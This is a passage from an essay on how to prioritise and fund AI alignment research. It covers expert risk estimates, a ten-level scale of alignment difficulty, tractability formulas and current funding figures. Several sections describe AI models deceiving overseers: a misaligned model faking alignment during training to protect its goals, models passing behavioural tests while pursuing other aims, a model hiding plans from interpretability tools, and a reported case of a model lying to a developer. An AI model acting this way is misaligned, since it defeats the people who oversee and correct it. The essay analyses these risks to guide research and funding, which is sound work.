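Finally, there has to be enough time between building this researcher and building something much more capable. Leike warns that automation may speed up AI progress too much to leave that time. A model that matches people at alignment research can probably also improve AI systems. The plan therefore fails unless the company chooses to use its machine-hours for alignment even though competitors might not, which is a business decision rather than a scientific one.

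The plan's weakest points are therefore trust and time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest known-answer experiments, which could test whether the agents can be trusted. If agents kept falling short of human researchers even as they improved at mathematics and coding, Leike should become less optimistic. If they matched human researchers even where reviewers usually make mistakes, much of the case against his view would no longer hold.

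Hubinger calls handing the research over to AI "a very good plan" but thinks people must still work on the hard parts. He expects automation to be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive. Aligning the AI researcher might itself require solving some of them. People who haven't worked on a problem also can't tell an AI what they need or judge how well it is doing. Finally, a race between companies could leave too little time at the end.

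### The parts Hubinger thinks are still hard

Hubinger divides the problem in two. One part is *outer alignment*, which he uses to mean overseeing systems smarter than the overseer. He says developers haven't really faced this problem yet, because people can still review what models do, even if long transcripts make reviewing slow.

*Inner alignment* means making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. Developers have encountered only an easy form of this problem, because the misaligned models they have found mostly wrote down their bad reasoning and showed their misalignment in staged scenarios.

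In early 2024 he estimated the chance of catastrophe from three possible causes. evhub, his forum account, published an update in November 2025:

| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Developers have met only versions that are easy to detect |
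| Training on long real-world tasks produces a power-seeking agent | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely tested |

The problem in the middle row could get worse as models improve. A model learns from its training text how many kinds of character behave, including fictional AIs. A weak model can imitate a clumsy fictional villain but would imitate a real superintelligence poorly. Once a model can do this well, training for high performance may favour the more capable character, and if that character is misaligned, it would be much better at hiding its misalignment.

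The last row concerns jobs such as running a company for years. Money and influence help with almost any long project, so training on such jobs rewards a model for acquiring them. Enough such training might produce a system with lasting goals of its own. That system would have a reason to act aligned during training to keep developers from changing those goals, so rewarding good results would no longer correct them.

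Hubinger wants to study this with *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so they know what their methods should find. If heavy training on long tasks repeatedly produced models that stayed honest, and checks of their internals confirmed this, his largest worry would shrink. Leike's optimism would be harder to defend if models trained this way learned to pass every behavioural test while pursuing other goals.

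His account is a year old, and some of its reassurances are now weaker. Models' written reasoning became harder to monitor in 2026, and Mythos 5's lies to a software developer went beyond a staged scenario.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, has suggested that alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, or harder, like the Apollo programme or proving whether P equals NP. Hubinger thinks that training away detectable faults would be enough if alignment is only as hard as the steam engine, and that nobody has good evidence against it being as hard as Apollo.

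Sammy Martin expanded this into a finer scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level names what would be enough to align AI powerful enough to transform the world:

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without plainly bad goals |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Extra feedback from AI, guided by written principles |
| 4 | Scalable oversight |
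| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI researchers help to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses advanced interpretability |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | Theory developed before such systems exist |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's AI |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The scale of alignment difficulty has two important thresholds. Above level 3, a model that gets perfect ratings from people has probably learned to please them, whatever its real goals are. Above level 7, Soares's sharp left turn happens, and experiments come too late or are too dangerous.

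The value of research on debate depends on how difficult alignment is. At level 2 difficulty, debate is unnecessary because ordinary human feedback already works. At level 4, it could be decisive. At level 6, it is useful but insufficient, since a model can satisfy even an excellent judge while hiding what it is doing. At level 8, it stops working when people need it most.

Two researchers can therefore agree about every debate experiment and still disagree about how valuable debate is. Suppose one gives a 50% chance to levels 4 and 5, and the other gives 5%. The first thinks better oversight is ten times as likely to be what's missing. Another good result from debate between today's models won't do much to reduce their disagreement.

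The same work can even look harmful if the true difficulty level is higher, because a method that makes models appear aligned can hide the problem and make the models easier to sell. Martin thinks this explains why people often complain that everyone more optimistic about alignment than they are is just working on capabilities.

Martin's scale of alignment difficulty oversimplifies in places. He ranks interpretability as harder than scalable oversight but admits it may turn out to be easier. The difficulty level may also rise as models improve. In 2023 he put GPT-4 at level 2 or 3 and said a slightly better model might need level 5, so researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is may be thinking of different systems.

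Some evidence bears on the level. When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, its measured misalignment rose, which suggests that good behaviour in tests isn't enough. Finding models that could also hide their plans from the best interpretability tools would point to level 7 or above.

### How much of the risk depends on effort

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates how the risk of AI takeover changes with how hard people try to prevent it. He puts the risk at 7% under Plan A, which involves international coordination and heavy investment in safety, and at 75% under Plan E, a fifth case in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

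*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* assumes for Plan C that a responsible company is in the lead and will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power and little support from anyone else.

If more effort never makes things worse, these figures imply a 25% chance that things go well even with almost no effort, a 7% chance that they go badly even under Plan A, and a 68% chance that the outcome depends on what people do. On Martin's scale, Greenblatt must think the middle levels are much more likely than either end.

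Other researchers think more effort would change much less. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. On that estimate, more alignment research could lower the risk by at most eight percentage points. His figures aren't strictly comparable with Greenblatt's, because an AI takeover needn't kill everyone. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he expects current strategies to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

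The plans differ largely in what governments and companies are willing to give up, including time, so the 68 points don't measure the value of hiring more alignment researchers. This distinction matters even more if Soares is right that alignment researchers' contributions don't add together. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

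The numbers are also one person's judgement, and nobody can rerun history to check them. Greenblatt has some evidence that effort helps, since basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected, even though people put less work into them than he had hoped. His view would be less plausible if companies that spent far more on alignment ended up with models no more trustworthy than their competitors'. Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso would have reason to doubt their view if serious misbehaviour kept returning after developers had apparently fixed it.

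### What surveys can add

Surveys may capture views beyond those of a few prominent people. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists about research on AI reliability and security. The specialists rated parts of a list of 105 research areas for importance and *tractability*, roughly how much progress extra resources would bring, according to the summary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

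According to a conference abstract of the *Expert Survey*, the most promising areas included tests for dangerous abilities, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents. Many of these are ways of noticing danger, and researchers can get much better at that without learning how to make a model safe.

The sample is small for such a long list of areas. If every specialist had rated half of them, the average area would have had only about 26 ratings. If specialists mostly rated areas they knew, some were judging the prospects of their own work. People who think an area is hopeless tend not to specialise in it, which would push its tractability score up.

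In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to imagine a world with practical safety measures. The experts expected these measures to make harms less severe, but still gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. They put several above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities. The risks also include problems such as unemployment, so the study offers little evidence about alignment research in particular.

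Informal polls in 2026 had worse selection problems. One series surveyed a panel of 15 people and any forum readers who chose to answer. One reader complained that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms. Questions about tractability have the same weakness. Someone who rates debate research as tractable may mean that it will produce better judges next year or that it will help to control a superintelligence, and a single score isn't enough to tell which.

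## How funders and researchers can divide their effort

People who disagree about which alignment problems are tractable still have to decide what to work on over the next year. Around 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a method for such decisions. He meant it for problems like fusion power, where nobody can estimate the remaining work even to within a factor of ten.

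### Problems of unknown difficulty

In the simplest version, each problem has a fixed difficulty. People solve it once they have put in that much work, and have nothing to show before then. Suppose we know only that a problem will take between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. If we have no idea of the scale, the answer is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Statisticians call this a *log-uniform* distribution. The chance of success within z researcher-years is then

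log(z ÷ 10) ÷ log(10,000 ÷ 10)

which is 33% for 100 researcher-years and 67% for 1,000. It takes almost exactly ten doublings to get from 10 to 10,000, so each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. The first doubling costs 10 researcher-years and the last costs about 5,000.

Some problems have no solution at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this is one of them, and that 100 researcher-years of work have failed. Failure was certain if the problem is unsolvable, and had a two-thirds chance if it is solvable. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is unsolvable is now

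0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6

| Researcher-years without success | Chance that the problem is unsolvable |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

Early failure is therefore fairly weak evidence that a problem is hopeless, which supports the reader who told MIRI that too few people had tried. But the chance that the next researcher-year brings success also falls, from about 0.7% at the start of the range to below 0.1% after 100 researcher-years without success.

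Whole fields seem to behave similarly. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources for science grow exponentially. US drug approvals have followed the same pattern. Young fields may do better. One study found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors in new fields, but only with the logarithm in mature ones.

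All this is a starting point for people who know almost nothing about a problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of the COVID vaccine. Doubling funding from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference, but doubling it from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither of the smaller sums could pay to vaccinate billions of people.

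### Splitting a budget between two problems

Suppose two problems have the same range of possible difficulty. The expected benefit of one more researcher-year on either is proportional to

value of a solution × chance that it is solvable ÷ total effort so far

Moving a researcher to the problem where this number is higher does more good. The best split makes the number equal for both problems, so each problem's total effort should be proportional to its value times the chance that it is solvable. For example, if one problem is certainly solvable and another is worth ten times as much but has a 20% chance of being solvable, the second should get 10 × 0.2 = 2 times the effort of the first. With 300 researcher-years, that means 200 for the riskier problem and 100 for the safer one.

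Funders don't need to find the exact best split, because an equal split would achieve 98% as much in expectation. Putting everything into the safer problem would achieve only 41% as much, so the serious mistake is to neglect the riskier, more valuable problem entirely. But with less than about 70 researcher-years in total, it is better to put everything into the riskier problem, because neither problem has any chance of success with less than 10 researcher-years of work.

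The split also needs revising as results come in. If both problems receive 100 researcher-years of work without success, the 20% falls to about 14%, and the best ratio falls from 2 to 1.4.

The rule applies to everyone's combined effort, so individual researchers don't have to divide their own time. They can work full-time on whichever problem is furthest below its share, though their own skills may matter more than the formula.

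The rule also assumes that solving one problem is useful without solving the other. If people need both solutions, the value and the chance of solvability affect the two problems equally, so they don't change the best way to divide effort. An equal split is then best, even if one problem looks much less promising. Someone who thinks a safe superintelligence requires both good oversight and good interpretability therefore has less reason to consider which is more tractable.

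### Deadlines, serial work and cheap AI labour

Without a deadline, somebody will probably solve a solvable problem eventually, and extra work mainly gets it solved sooner. But if AI may soon become too capable to correct, a late solution could be useless.

Deadlines matter most for problems that few people can work on. Suppose the 300 researcher-years come from 60 people working for five years, and only 15 of them have the background to work on the riskier problem. Those 15 can contribute at most 75 researcher-years, so the other 225 should go to the safer problem. The ratio of riskier to safer work is then 1 to 3 instead of 2 to 1.

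Serial work makes this worse. If the riskier problem begins with four years of work that nobody can speed up, starting five years before the deadline leaves one year for everything else. If only three years remain, the problem can't be solved in time, so it should get nothing unless the deadline might move. This is a good reason to fund serial work early, even when other projects look more productive this year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

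Suppose AI agents make work on an automatically scored problem ten times cheaper. The same budget then buys ten times as much work, which adds about 33 percentage points to the chance of success. But doubling the budget still adds only 10 points, as before, so the best split of the money stays the same if all the work is done at the new price. Work done before the price fell counts for less, because agents could redo it for a tenth of the cost, so a burst of extra spending may be worthwhile at first.

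The split does change if agents become cheap enough to cover the whole range of difficulty. At a hundredth of the old price, the money for 100 researcher-years buys 10,000. Any further money should go to problems that agents can't yet work on. Africa recommends something like this for alignment now. He thinks funders should stop paying mainly for people to run well-specified experiments, and instead pay for open-ended research and formalisation.

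### The case for following tractability

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules suggest funding problems where people can already tell what works. Researchers learn faster on these problems, and their results may help with harder ones later. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* quotes AI researcher Connor Leahy's warning that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

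Differences in tractability may be smaller than they look, though. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* assumes that each doubling of resources gives a typical problem a 10% chance of being solved. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved with one doubling, while one ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore lie between these extremes.

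The value of a solution can vary by more than a factor of 100, so an important problem may be worth funding even if it looks very hard. This argument fails for problems that are unsolvable, that nobody knows how to start on, or that resemble clearing a pile of rubbish, where each extra worker removes about the same amount. Someone who thinks alignment theory is thousands of times less tractable than benchmark work should be able to say which exception applies. For MIRI, the exception was probably the lack of a starting point, since one commenter reports that MIRI saw no promising way to approach the core problem.

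### The streetlight objection

The best-known objection is named after a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that most alignment researchers similarly work on problems that are easy to study rather than the ones that need solving.

He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is making progress on something, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work will matter. As this repeats, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they are the right ones.

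Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from the hard parts and then find reasons to work on something else. He would recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because they can borrow tools from other subjects.

One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, and that he was wrong about the technical background of people entering the field. Another commenter pointed out that experts once dismissed language models in a similar way. Many academics thought little of GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws that guided later models, but both turned out to be steps towards far more capable AI. Wentworth answers that one can often tell which work won't help by asking whether it will still be relevant once the rest of the problem is solved. He concedes that interpretability could plausibly handle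 the core problems, but only with about ten times as much time as we seem to have.

The story of Alice and Bob is more convincing than the claim about flinching. It doesn't require anyone to be foolish, and funders who compare projects by their visible output would produce the result it describes. But as Wentworth acknowledges, the story can't show that Bob chose the wrong problem. Funders could reduce the bias by judging each project against what they expected from that problem, so that a well-explained failure on a hard problem counts in the project's favor. This won't be easy, because both good and bad work on a new problem may look like no progress for years.

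### When solving the visible problems could backfire

Choosing problems for their tractability might even do harm. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from ones they would overlook. Leaders probably won't deploy an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving it therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they have overlooked. Dai concludes that drawing attention to an overlooked problem may be almost as good as solving it.

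The argument depends on leaders waiting for solutions, which one commenter doubts. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra despite its less readable reasoning also suggests that visible problems don't reliably stop deployment. If companies deploy anyway, solving the visible problems makes the deployed systems safer.

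Another reply, which Dai attributes to Christiano, is that work on current models can build the knowledge people need for less visible problems. This seems right for some work, such as training a strong model under a weak supervisor, but less convincing for a fix that removes a symptom without adding to that knowledge. Funders can ask what a project would teach them about later systems if it succeeded, and give less weight to a higher score alone.

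### Paying to make a problem measurable

Funders can try to make a problem more tractable by paying someone to find a better measure or to state the question precisely enough for others to work on it.

The formula gives a rough idea of when this is worthwhile. Suppose a funder has 100 researcher-years to spend on a solvable problem with no automatic score. Working on it directly gives a 33% chance of success. Alternatively, the funder could spend 20 researcher-years looking for a score that would let AI agents do the remaining work at a tenth of the cost:

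- If the search succeeds, the other 80 researcher-years are worth 800, and the chance of solving the problem is 63%.
- If it fails, the other 80 still give a 30% chance.

The search is therefore worth paying for if it has more than about a 10% chance of success. It would be worth even more if a failed search taught researchers something about the problem.

ARC's experience supports spending on this, since its work on estimators sped up once it had sampling as a baseline to beat. But the calculation assumes that the new score measures the right thing. A misleading score could be worse than none, because thousands of agents would optimise for it and everyone would think the work was going well. Some of the money should pay people who didn't design the score to look for ways of raising it without solving the problem.

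Africa thinks the most helpful advance would be new ways to check claims about alignment, such as tools that quickly turn a formal definition into predictions researchers can test. Such a tool could help with many problems at once, but no single research team has much reason to build it.

### Where the money and people go now

Spending on AI safety is growing very quickly. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough estimates for the five largest funders:

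| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |

Including the smaller funders raises the total from about $550 million to nearly $1.8 billion, though this counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Only part of the total pays for alignment research.

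The number of researchers is growing much more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500. Funders who triple their spending in a year can't hire three times as many experienced researchers, so much of the money will probably go to computing power and higher salaries.

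Figures for individual research problems are scarce. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made in 2024, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. That share roughly fits the streetlight objection, though many harder problems do lack good tests. The balance may have changed since, because the $160 million grant to Resolution for theory and rigorous experiments is nearly six times the total analyzed.

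The UK's Alignment Project is smaller but unusually varied. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The 60 projects were chosen from more than 800 applications and include work by economists at Yale and MIT on how rules and incentives could keep AI under control. UK AISI planned another round for the summer, but its page *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

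The leading AI companies don't seem to publish what they spend on alignment, so any estimate has a large gap. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* claims that the companies' safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Resolution has an interest in making this claim because it is raising money for an alternative. But if it is right, outside funders should favour work the companies neglect over duplicating what they already do well.

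More money may be coming. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Relying on this money also ties safety budgets to AI share prices. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported Claude's estimate of a 10% chance, but would have guessed higher. Organisations with ten-year projects might want some of their money in advance.

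### Small bets and large grants

Someone also has to choose the projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post from May 2026, says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. This puzzled a commenter, because SFF hires people temporarily to direct millions of dollars and he could already name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. The reply was that some organisations want other funders, some fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, and some are waiting for a review.

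A shortage of grantmakers favours large grants, since a $20 million grant doesn't take 200 times as long to assess as a $100,000 one. This is a disadvantage for neglected problems, which may need many small attempts before anyone knows which work deserves a large grant.

One way around this is *regranting*, in which a funder gives part-time grantmakers their own budgets and lets them choose what to fund. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four of them gave $143,000 in 2023 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later joined Resolution. Manifund now values that stake at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting altogether. Manifund is raising money for the programme and chose its best examples, and its valuation measures how much funding Timaeus attracted, not progress towards aligned AI. Still, the example shows that $143,000 can be enough to get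 a neglected approach started.

Small bets work best with a stopping rule agreed in advance. The simplest rule is to stop when another researcher-year would do more good elsewhere. For an unfamiliar problem, it is easier to set a date and say what result would justify more money, such as a method that beats sampling on a trained network. A failed bet shouldn't end all work on the problem, since early failure is only weak evidence under the formula.

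### Prizes and long grants

Prizes suit problems where judges can recognise a good answer. They reach people whom grantmakers have never heard of, and the funder pays only for success. ARC's 2022 competition cost about $1,400 per proposal. But entrants who fail go unpaid, which discourages anyone who would need years to produce something worth submitting. That may be partly why so many of the 2022 proposals repeated familiar ideas. ARC's newer competition on estimating a network's output should work better, because a program can score the entries.

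Long grants suit work that may produce nothing visible for years. One commenter on Wentworth's essay notes that Einstein took about ten years to go from the first inkling of a theory to a publishable result. But a funder may not be able to tell patient work from aimless work. Soares's worry that alignment researchers can't easily combine their efforts also applies even if each has secure funding.

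A grant can also be partly guaranteed and partly conditional. The conditional part of Resolution's grant depends on whether the organisation can use the money, which is much easier to check than whether its research is succeeding. The guaranteed part includes a small budget for regranting, so some of the money can reach outside researchers. Nobody seems to have directly compared prizes with long grants for alignment, so a funder with a large budget has good reason to try both.

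### Buying time

Slowing the development of more capable AI would also help researchers. Suppose 100 people are working on a problem with three years left. A fourth year raises the total from 300 researcher-years to 400 and, if the problem is solvable, adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of success. Hiring 33 more people at the start would do the same for that one problem, but a delay helps with every problem, so funders don't need to know which one is the bottleneck.

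Delay is more valuable when some of the work is serial. In the earlier example of a project with four years of serial work, moving the deadline from five years to six cuts the team needed from 36 people to 18. If the true difficulty is near the top of Martin's scale, extra time may be more useful than anything else funders could pay for.

It is much less certain that anyone can secure that time. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving says slowing down would be hard, but that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough. A commenter on Wentworth's essay doubts that individual leaders have much choice, and compares them to drivers who lose their jobs as soon as they reach for the brakes. If the commenter is right, money for persuading companies one at a time would achieve less than money for rules that bind all of them or for ways to check compliance. A delay would also postpone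 the benefits of better AI, and would do little for alignment if researchers lost access to the models they need to study.

Alignment research can itself shorten the time left to solve alignment. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* raises this concern about automating alignment work, which might also make AI more capable. It says Resolution will probably avoid such work. Funders could make avoiding it a condition of their grants, which would be far easier than trying to regain the time later.
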